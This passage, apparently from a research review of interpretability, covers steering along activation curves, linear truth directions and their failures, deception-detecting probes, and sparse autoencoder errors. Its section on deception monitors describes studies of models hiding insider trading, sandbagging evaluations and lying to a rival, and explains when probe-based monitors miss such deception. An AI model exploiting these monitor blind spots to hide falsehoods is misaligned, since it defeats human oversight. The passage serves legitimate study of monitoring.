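That alone doesn't explain the jump. As a point moves along this line, its angle still passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, so a model that read only the angle would name them in order, though from a much weaker signal. The extra dimensions can explain why the model skips them. Suppose the score for each day is the inner product of the activation with that day's vector. With a very slow fall-off, Karkada and colleagues' theory gives inner products proportional to 8 for a day with itself and 2, −2 and −4 for days one, two and three steps apart. Halfway between Monday and Thursday, those two days each score (8 − 4)/2 = 2,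 while Tuesday and Wednesday each score (2 − 2)/2 = 0, so the model would switch straight from Monday to Thursday. If the scores depended only on the flat circle, Tuesday and Wednesday would score highest at that point.

The researchers measured how natural each output was by its distance from the closest point on the output curve. The distance between two lists of probabilities, p and q, is the negative logarithm of their overlap, the sum of √(pᵢqᵢ), which is 1 when the lists are identical. The total distance over the 50 steps was about 2.8 times as large on the straight path as along the curve.

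The absolute difference between the straight and curved paths varies a lot between tasks. For weekdays, the totals correspond to a typical overlap of about 98% on the straight path and 99% along the curve, so most outputs on both paths were close to natural. For ages, the overlaps are about 76% and 90%.

Two features of the method favour the curve. First, the curve passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model is expected to name those days on the way. A harder test would leave a day's average out when fitting the curve and check whether steering along it still makes the model name that day. Second, steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components of the prompt's activation, while steering along the straight path replaced the whole activation. Losing the rest of the activation may have caused some of the unnatural outputs.

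### From outputs back to activations

In the reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that produce it. The search started from a straight line and could change 32 of the principal components. The path it found was much closer to the activation curve than the straight line was. This is better evidence than the correlations, because they optimized the path only to match the outputs, without using the activation curve.

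The match is still loose. An R² of 0.77 leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained, and for ages more than half is unexplained. The outputs also don't determine a unique path, because seven independent probabilities aren't enough to fix 32 coordinates. On every task except weekdays, the researchers added a small penalty to keep the search away from activations with unusually large norms. That penalty may favour a curved path, although weekdays reached 0.77 without it.

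### A car on a hill

Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car drives back and forth in a valley. The network's activations for the car's position form a curve that folds back on itself. When they moved the activations along the curve, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill. When they moved the activations straight across instead, the car blurred and then jumped to the end point. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview from the company where many of these researchers work, describes the regions off the curve as "voids" that the network can't handle.

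Distances along the curve correlated with output distances at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the researchers computed these "outputs" from the distances between each activation and the average activations for different positions, rather than using the predicted frames, so the 0.99 compares the activations with a function of themselves. The predicted frames are the independent evidence, and they support the same conclusion less precisely.

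### What the averages leave out

The fitted curve is an idealisation in Norton's sense. Like the character-count curve, it hides differences between the activations that were averaged together. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers also grouped weekday questions by the size of the number added, and found several circles stacked into a curved cylinder. The model's answers were less certain on the circles for larger numbers, and a single loop through the averages can't represent that difference.

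Layer 28 also comes after the model has worked out its answer, so these experiments concern how it represents an answer rather than how it does the addition. The researchers chose tasks with a known order in which the outputs are the concepts themselves. One partial exception used 25 unrelated nouns arranged on a grid, and Llama could learn the arrangement only from a long random walk in the prompt. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the position along that axis and barely changed the position along the other. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, where nobody can supply an order in advance and a single token may not be enough to determine the model's position on the curve.

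## Truth as a direction

Truth has only two values, so its simplest geometric description is a single direction in activation space, with true statements further along it than false ones. If a language model had one such direction for everything it reads and writes, a monitor could use it to detect the model's falsehoods without checking any facts. Since 2023, researchers have found directions that separate true from false statements in many models. How well they do so depends on the wording of the statements, the task, the layer and the preceding conversation.

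### Two ways to find the direction

To find a truth direction, researchers run a model on statements labelled true or false and record an activation for each, usually at the last token. The simplest method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The other common method, logistic regression, trains a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's components, to predict the labels.

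These methods can disagree even when the model writes truth in exactly one direction. Suppose every activation equals τ(1, 0) + f(1, 1), where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is the value of an unrelated feature that varies widely. Averaging cancels f, so the difference of averages is (2, 0). Adding this vector to a false statement's activation turns it into a true one's. But it is a poor direction for reading truth, because the score along it is proportional to τ + f, and a large f can make a false statement look true. Logistic regression finds a direction close to (1, −1), along which f cancels and the score is τ. This direction works well for reading truth, but adding it to an activation is the wrong intervention because it also changes f. This is an example of the mismatch between writing and reading directions that Garg and colleagues described.

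Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared both methods on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their statements were simple claims about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger. Some versions added "not", or joined two claims with "and" or "or". In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words.

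A probe might detect plausible text instead of truth. True statements are usually plausible, but negation can make a false statement more plausible than a true one. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, though it would make the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained other probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in a likely or unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so plausibility alone can't explain the transfer between topics.

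They then added each direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the output favoured "TRUE" as strongly as it does for true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-averages direction computed from city statements and their negations scored 0.85, while the logistic regression direction scored 0.33. The two probes had very similar accuracy, so accuracy was a poor guide to which direction the model uses.

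However, the direction for likely text scored 0.70 in the same test. Marks and Tegmark ran all these interventions on Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so it is hard to tell which of the two they changed. Negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would be a better test.

### A plane for negated statements

Marks and Tegmark's plots already showed that one direction isn't always enough. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction to those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two forms separated in the same direction. Levinstein and Herrmann had also shown that an earlier truth classifier, trained on statements without "not", failed on their negations.

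Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

m + τ·t + τ·s·p

Here m is the average activation for the topic, τ is again +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity direction p points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

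Suppose t and p are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 1.2. Researchers who train a probe only on affirmative statements will find the direction t + p, because those statements differ only along that direction. The table shows the results of applying the probe to negated statements, after subtracting the topic average.

| Statement | Activation | Score along t + p | Score along t |
|---|---|---|---|
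| True, affirmative | t + p | 1 + 1.44 = 2.44 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | −t − p | −1 − 1.44 = −2.44 | −1 |
| True, negated | t − p | 1 − 1.44 = −0.44 | 1 |
| False, negated | −t + p | −1 + 1.44 = 0.44 | −1 |

The probe is always right about affirmative statements and always wrong about negated ones. If p had a length of 1 instead, all negated statements would score 0, and the probe couldn't separate the true ones from the false ones. With a length of 0.8, true negated statements would score 0.36 and false ones −0.36, so the order would be right but the margin much smaller. Whether a probe transfers to negated statements can therefore depend entirely on the relative lengths of t and p. Training on equal numbers of both kinds avoids the problem, because p then cancels in the averages.

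In LLaMA3-8B, the fitted t separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUC of 0.98. AUC is the share of true–false pairs ranked correctly, so guessing gives 0.5 and a complete reversal gives 0. Bürger and colleagues found similar planes in models from the Gemma and Mistral families.

The two-dimensional plane captured more than 60% of the variance among the average activations for true and false statements on each topic, but only about 10% of the variance in the original activations. After the researchers removed the plane from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it failed on other topics. They therefore claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions.

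They also tested whether a detector trained on simple facts could catch lies. LLaMA3-8B played roles such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, sometimes with an incentive to lie. A detector based on t classified 94% of 104 unambiguous replies correctly, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

### How far a direction carries over

Later work has tested truth directions on more models, layers and tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different capability. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compared directions from different kinds of question. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) varied the layer, task difficulty and instructions. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), the independent researcher Vicidomini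 measured how much a probe gains over the main direction of difference between true and false statements.

| Study | Models | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues, June 2025 | Eight Llama models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Probes trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones, for six topics | Better than chance on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
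| Azizian and colleagues, June 2025 | Three models, up to 8 billion parameters | Probes for whether the model's own answer is correct, on seven question-answering and maths datasets | Most cosines below 0.5, with transfer mainly between similar tasks |
| Poulis and colleagues, April 2026 | Four Llama and Gemma models, 2 to 9 billion parameters | Probes at every layer for facts, counting and arithmetic | A probe trained on counting two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on counting five, where a dedicated probe had 0.82 |
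| Vicidomini, July 2026 | Fourteen models, up to about 3 billion parameters | AUC of a single axis against that of a trained probe | In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a gap of 0.051 for common facts, 0.062 for obscure ones and 0.203 for a mixture of datasets |

Differences between layers help explain the results on negation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 ranked negated ones almost perfectly in reverse. At layer 7, p accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t for about 10%. Variance grows with the square of length, so p was nearly twice as long as t, and the formula predicts reversed scores. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, t accounted for more of the variance than p, and the probes transferred correctly to negated statements.

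Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane is a transitional stage in the model's processing. If so, Bao and colleagues' results may partly reflect at which layer each model makes the transition. They tested each model only at the layer that best separated true from false statements, which was layer 12 or 13 in the smaller models. Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics there, but it might succeed in a later layer. Their comparison with an untrained network still shows that the directions come from training. Probes for statements about animals had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights, compared with 1.0 for the trained network.

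Azizian and colleagues' labels record whether the model answered a question correctly, while the other researchers' labels record whether a statement is true. A model can represent a sentence as false without being capable of detecting that its own answer is wrong. Azizian and colleagues' probes transferred well between TriviaQA and NQ, two collections of general-knowledge questions, but poorly between general knowledge and biology or maths.

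"Orthogonal" is also a strong word for cosines merely below 0.5. In the main model studied, which has 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.017, so a cosine of 0.2 is about twelve times the typical value. The cosine between two probes explained only about a third of the variation in how well they transferred.

Probes for two tasks can have a low cosine even when the model represents truth along the same direction in both. Extend the earlier example to three coordinates, and let truth lie along (1, 0, 0) in both tasks. Suppose the unrelated feature lies along (1, 1, 0) in the first task and (1, 0, 1) in the second. The best probes are then (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), respectively. The cosine between them is 0.5, and each can fail on the other's task. A probe trained on both tasks could use (1, −1, −1), which correctly separates true from false statements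 in each.

Azizian and colleagues' other experiments are consistent with this possibility but don't establish it. Probes trained on all seven datasets together did only slightly worse than probes trained for a single task, but they did substantially worse when the target task was left out of training. Comparing differences of averages would test more directly whether the tasks share a direction. Whichever explanation is right, the failure matters for a probe used as a monitor, because it will still misclassify examples from a task left out of its training, much as the simplified bracket networks failed on new strings.

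Bao and colleagues report that probes trained on simple statements also work on question answering, which seems to contradict Azizian and colleagues' results. Some of the disagreement may come from how the two teams judge success. In their tests of negation and other logical changes, Bao and colleagues count any AUC above 0.5 as successful transfer, whereas Azizian and colleagues measure how far a probe falls short of one trained on the target task. A probe with an AUC of 0.7, where a dedicated probe has 0.9, would meet Bao and colleagues' standard but not Azizian and colleagues'.

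Difficulty and instructions matter too. Poulis and colleagues attribute the failure on counting to the number of steps needed to judge a statement. But the harder statements were also longer, and the researchers did not check whether the models could judge them correctly when asked. Adding "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements produced probes almost perpendicular to those found without it, while differently worded instructions gave well-aligned probes. Instructions also made some directions more general. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts without instructions, but had an average AUC of 0.96 with them.

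### Does missing knowledge add dimensions?

Vicidomini found that a trained probe separates true statements from false ones better than a single axis does, which could be another sign that truth has more than one dimension. His axis is the main direction of difference between true and false versions of the same sentence, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". On 45 pairs of common facts, the axis had an AUC of 0.938 and the probe had 0.989. On a dataset of more obscure facts, the figures were 0.792 and 0.854. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of the obscure facts, and Vicidomini concludes that truth spreads over more dimensions when a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

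The evidence for this is weak. The gap grew by only 0.011 between common and obscure facts but by far more when he mixed two datasets, so the variety of the statements seems to matter much more than how well the model has learned the facts. He reports that within each model family, the gap is smaller for models that have learned more facts, but his figures include exceptions. For example, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B completed slightly fewer facts than the base version (34% against 36%), yet its gap was 0.007, compared with the base version's 0.098.

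Comparing ranking errors by their ratio instead of their difference reverses the trend. On common facts, the axis ranked 6.2% of true–false pairs wrongly and the probe 1.1%, so the axis made more than five times as many errors. On obscure facts, the axis made 1.4 times as many as the probe.

A performance gap between the difference of averages and a linear probe doesn't show how many dimensions truth has, because both methods use a single direction. In the first example, truth had one dimension, but the difference of averages still did worse than the probe because of the unrelated feature. The gap may therefore reflect interference from other features rather than extra dimensions of truth.

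### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Most of these experiments test isolated statements. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a truth direction keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and used logistic regression to find a direction that separated the factual answers from the nonfactual ones.

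When the researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few wrong answers, the separation reversed. This suggested that the direction might have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore retrained the direction on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to separate factual answers from false ones in both cases.

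The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end of each conversation, answers about its subject that were labelled non-factual scored as more factual than the correct ones. Answers to basic science questions mostly stayed in the right order. Gemma had not written these conversations, but a similar conversation with Gemma had much the same effect.

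The model's answers changed along with the direction. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the direction switched each time the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories caused much smaller changes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the direction reflects the role the model is playing, rather than a lasting change in what it knows.

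The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers found a separate direction, just before the answer, and pushing activations along it usually made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. In the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely.

They tested only a small number of conversations, and the reversals were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of the model and largely absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. The steering direction also came from a different token than the factuality direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction itself affects the answer. But the reversals do show that a direction can work on thousands of isolated questions and still give the wrong reading later in a conversation.

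### Monitors for deception

A model can say something false by mistake, so a monitor for deception needs to detect more than falsehood. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probe had an AUC above 0.96 in tests where models hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on evaluations.

This success did not extend to every kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets and got an average AUC of 0.689. The AUC was 0.374 on one dataset, in which models are pressured to contradict facts they have learned. Probes trained separately on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the information but the general probe used the wrong direction.

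The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, far more than the choice of layer or training facts did. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, raised the average AUC to 0.721. Matching a probe to each type of deception raised it to 0.797, but the researchers picked those probes after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is the most such matching could achieve with their set of probes.

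Training probes on more varied text can help them generalize. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes for the Gemma 3 family were fragile when trained on narrow data. Probes trained on several styles of text reached average AUCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen, in both the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models. This is good evidence that probes can handle new writing styles, but a new kind of deception may be a larger change.

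A monitor with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 95% of deceptive replies but also flags 5% of honest ones, only about 2% of its alarms will be correct. Natarajan and colleagues cite work by Parrack and colleagues in which probes of this kind often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

The choice of training examples can make a truth probe score far below chance, a result that might otherwise suggest that the model has learned to hide the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling an ally a secret bit and for telling a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with the rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations.

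With the ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so the training examples can't show which of the two the probe has learned. With the rival they are always opposite, so a probe that has learned the required answer will predict the opposite of the true bit. Training only on affirmative statements creates the same problem, except that the word "not" causes the reversal instead of a change of listener.

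The successful probe may simply read a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with the rival. Developers of a real monitor would need similar examples of their model deceiving people, which are hard to collect for kinds of deception that nobody has yet caught.

Testing a probe on honest behaviour doesn't solve this. In another experiment, Jayabahu trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B under one system prompt and retrained it under another. Both versions were 100% accurate in new conversations with the ally, but on the same conversations with the rival, the original had an AUC of 0.986 and the retrained one 0.080.

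Conversations make it harder to check a monitor while it is in use, because the direction can still separate right answers from wrong ones on general facts when it no longer does so on the subject being discussed. In Lampinen and colleagues' chakras conversation, general facts kept their order while answers about chakras reversed, so the monitor would probably have passed a check based on a few simple factual questions. To detect the reversal, an operator would need test questions about the conversation's subject, with answers known in advance. Operators are least likely to have such questions where a monitor would be most useful.

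## Sparse autoencoders and what they leave unexplained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from a network's activations by reconstructing each activation from a few of those directions. Unlike the search for a truth direction, this requires no labels or list of concepts. Researchers then try to work out what each direction represents from the texts that activate it.

For an activation x, an SAE computes a list of numbers z and then a reconstruction x̂:

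z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, a unit of the SAE, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. An SAE usually has many more latents than x has coordinates. The two b's are learned constants, and the function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + S(z)

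which is the squared error plus a penalty for using too many latents. In a ReLU SAE, S is proportional to the sum of the entries of z. A JumpReLU SAE sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and S is proportional to the number of nonzero entries. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries and needs no penalty.

Shi and colleagues list five assumptions behind this design: features are linear, each one has a single dimension, only a few are active at once, each can be found within one layer, and the data determine the dictionary uniquely. Training produces a dictionary whether or not these assumptions hold.

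### Missing variance and lost performance

Researchers commonly judge an SAE by the share of the variance it leaves unexplained, or by how much the language model's loss rises when x̂ replaces x. Massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, can make the first measure look excellent with little contribution from most of the dictionary. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on ten language models and found that these activations put 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along the first principal component.

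The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant component unexplained. If that component holds a share w of the total variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. In GPT-2, where w is 0.97, leaving 0.4% of the total variance unexplained means leaving about 13% of the variance outside the component unexplained.

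Ignoring the first component would also be a mistake, because massive activations attract attention from other tokens and models can depend on them. Delisle and Tan therefore removed the component before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With the same number of active latents, the loss increase from inserting these reconstructions was up to 44% smaller than from inserting ordinary ones. The error outside the component fell by up to 34%.

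An SAE can also use much of its dictionary to represent variance that hardly affects the output. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which the direction with the most variance had no functional effect after the first token of a text. An SAE trained to reconstruct activations used 593 latents for this direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used two.

Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors raised a model's loss more than random errors of the same size, which suggested that SAEs lose something especially important. Later experiments compared SAE errors with shifts along the difference between two real activations, and the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. Random errors had been a poor baseline because models tolerate random noise better than realistic changes.

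### The part of the error that a linear map predicts

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error, e = x − x̂. They fitted the linear map B that best predicts e from x, and split the error into the predicted part, Bx, and the remainder, e − Bx, which they called nonlinear error.

Suppose a network has ten perpendicular features and the SAE has learned nine of them perfectly. The error is then the tenth feature's contribution, and projecting x onto that feature's direction predicts it exactly. Now suppose the SAE has learned all ten but outputs zero for the tenth whenever its value is below 0.5. The error grows with the feature's value up to 0.5 and then drops to zero. No linear map of x can reproduce that pattern.

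Engels and colleagues tested public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear maps from the activations to the SAE error on 150,000 of these and scored them on the rest. The maps predicted between 15 and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95, as one would expect if the error consisted largely of features the SAE hadn't learned. When features are perpendicular and each is either on or off, the squared length is a weighted count of the active ones, which a linear probe can compute.

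The figures for the error vector are averages over coordinates, and Shi and colleagues warn against reading them as shares of the total error. For example, if one coordinate of the error has a variance of 99 and another has a variance of 1, a map that predicts the second perfectly and the first not at all scores 50% on average but explains only 1% of the total variance.

As dictionaries grew, the predictable part shrank. In the two middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant when the number of active latents was held fixed. It fell slightly in some other layers. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the total unexplained share of the variance with the formula

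0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. This gives about 31% for 16,000 latents, 25% for 131,000 and 22% for a million. The limit of 18.6% is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries they tested, and a different kind of SAE might go below it. Larger SAEs also made their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that the error has three sources: features the SAE hasn't learned, dense structure that no short sum of directions can express, and mistakes the SAE introduces when reconstructing features it has learned. They tested their method of estimating these parts on artificial activations built from an SAE's own directions, where they could control each source. Their estimates of the dense part and the introduced part had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. The method didn't work as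 expected on sums of random directions, so its success depends on the structure of the activations.

One experiment casts some doubt on the idea that the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the autoencoder introduces. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for a better combination of latents. The total unexplained share fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. If the encoder's choice of latents were the main cause of that error, a better choice should have reduced it. The cause may lie in the learned directions or in the activations themselves.

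They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the SAE trained on the predictable part. The nonlinear-error SAE's latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the two parts are not as distinct as signal and noise.

When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. So the part that larger dictionaries failed to reduce was about as important, for its size, as the part they did reduce.

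### Different quantities called dark matter

Researchers often call what an SAE or a related method leaves out its "dark matter". Shi and colleagues show that published figures for dark matter measure different things.

| What is missing | Model | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | At most 35% |
| Variance of the activations | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 18.6% in the extrapolated limit |
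| Influence along paths from input to output | An 18-layer model | 39% |
| A satisfying explanation of how the model handled a prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About three quarters of prompts |

These measures cannot be converted into one another. A component with little variance can have a large effect on the output, as the experiment on swapping parts of concept vectors showed. A single missing step can spoil the explanation of a prompt even if it carries little of the total influence. The figure for prompts depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as a satisfying explanation, which they call difficult to quantify.

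### Covering a circle with directions

An SAE builds everything from straight directions, but it can reconstruct a curve perfectly and still describe it badly, so curvature is not necessarily the third source of error in the table's first rows. Suppose a dictionary has directions spaced evenly around a circle of radius one. If only one latent may be active, the best reconstruction of a point on the circle is its projection onto the nearest direction, and the error is the sine of the angle between them. With ten directions, the angle is at most 18 degrees and the error at most 0.309. Using twenty directions lowers these limits to 9 degrees and 0.156.

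If two latents can be active at once, the error is zero everywhere, because each point on the circle is a combination of the two directions on either side of it. But each latent responds to only part of the circle, and no single direction represents the whole circle.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can represent a manifold. The SAE captures the manifold if one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it, with no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. It tiles the manifold if different latents respond to different regions. Tiling can be shattering, where distant points share almost no latents, or dilution, where latents overlap heavily but no small group covers the whole manifold.

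To see when each occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They trained TopK SAEs on sparse mixtures of these shapes and varied the number of active latents. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. They shattered the shapes with fewer and diluted them with many more. Researchers usually treat this number as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, but it also affects what kind of description they get.

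Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. For calendar years, many latents responded to a particular last digit and so became active every ten years, while others responded to a particular decade.

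The ten latents that cover the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku are another example of tiling. Earlier work tried to find such groups, without knowing in advance what they represent, by looking for latents with similar directions. This can miss latents that belong together, because those that cover opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions.

Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped latents by how they activate together. One of their methods uses the Ising model, from physics, to estimate how strongly each latent in a pair promotes or inhibits the other after accounting for the remaining latents. Latents that share a manifold may strongly inhibit each other if each covers a different region. In a small test on nine latents from three known manifolds, this method recovered the groups, while similarity of direction did not. It also found a group the researchers hadn't been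 looking for, related to measurement error and imprecision in science.

### Why a larger dictionary may find few new features

Adding latents can lower a sparse autoencoder's training objective even when it already reconstructs a circle perfectly. The sum of the two active latents' strengths, averaged around the circle, is 1.27 with four evenly spaced directions, 1.03 with ten and 1.008 with twenty. All three dictionaries have zero error, so a penalty on this sum favours the largest. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that ReLU SAEs trained on a circle kept reducing their objective in this way until they had dozens of latents.

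This could be a serious problem when an SAE has to represent many features. Michaud and colleagues suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that the loss on a feature falls as n^(−β) when n latents represent it. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

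N^((1+β)/(1+α))

because adding latents to common manifolds pays better than representing rare features. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary a hundred times as large finds only about 25 times as many features. In one simulation, a single common manifold absorbed so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features.

Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the values of α and β, which nobody knows. Michaud and colleagues suggest that α is between 0.5 and 0.7 because, in public SAEs, latent frequency fell with rank at exponents of 0.57 to 0.74. But in their model this exponent is 1 + α, which would make α negative, so the estimate looks doubtful. They measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions.

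Their more reassuring result came from shapes whose points vary in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature varied in intensity. On these shapes, SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This is probably because each latent in the encoder has a fixed threshold, so it can pick out a narrow arc at one radius but not at every radius. For example, on a circle of radius one, a latent that is active when its inner product with x exceeds 0.95 covers about 18 degrees on each side of its direction. At radius two, the same latent covers about 62 degrees on each side, and at radius 0.5 it never activates.

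Michaud and colleagues checked public SAEs for Gemma 2 and found few latents with a neighbour pointing in almost exactly the same direction. Dense tiling would produce many such neighbours, so this is some evidence against the worst case. Such neighbours were common among the latents for Inception-v1, an image classifier, although some may have been duplicates.

### Equal errors from different dictionaries

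Rotating all ten directions around the circle by the same angle gives another dictionary with exactly the same error. Researchers therefore can't tell from low error which dictionary is right. Sometimes a misleading dictionary even scores better on the training objective.

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" along w₁ and "is the word *short*" along a perpendicular direction w₂, each with a value of 1 when it applies. To reconstruct the activation for "short", a dictionary containing w₁ and w₂ needs both latents, with strengths that sum to 2, while a dictionary containing w₁ and w₁ + w₂ needs only its second latent, with a strength of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word's activation exactly, but a penalty on the sum of the strengths is lower for the second, whose "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". Researchers call this absorption. Shi and colleagues describe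 a latent in Gemma-2-2B that activates on words starting with S but not on "short", which has its own latent.

Delisle and Tan found a more widespread kind of non-uniqueness by training SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. They ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they removed each one from the reconstruction. In the most affected models, the latents that seemed most important were less reproducible than latents chosen at random. On average, about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. Two latents counted as counterparts if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7.

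The massive activations cause different training runs to learn different latents. Suppose an activation is a·(1, 0). One latent along (1, 0) can reconstruct it with strength a. Two latents along (cos φ, sin φ) and (cos φ, −sin φ) can also reconstruct it, each with strength a/(2 cos φ), because their second coordinates cancel. Any φ below 90 degrees works. A TopK SAE limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate, so it doesn't favor any particular angle, and different runs can end up with different ones.

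This also explains why such latents look important. At φ = 60 degrees, removing one latent leaves (0.5a, 0.87a) or its mirror image, which loses half the original activation and adds a large sideways error. Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top 50 latents that lie outside the first principal component. In the four models they tested, this reproduced 88 to 100% of the average rise in loss from removing the whole latent. Much of a latent's measured importance therefore came from breaking a cancellation that the SAE had created.

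In GPT-2, adding a small penalty on the sum of strengths raised the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run from 6% to 95%, while the reconstruction error and the number of active latents changed by less than 1%. The number of latents partly aligned with the component rose from 65 to 1,307 instead of shrinking to the single latent of the simple example, but these latents became much more consistent between runs.

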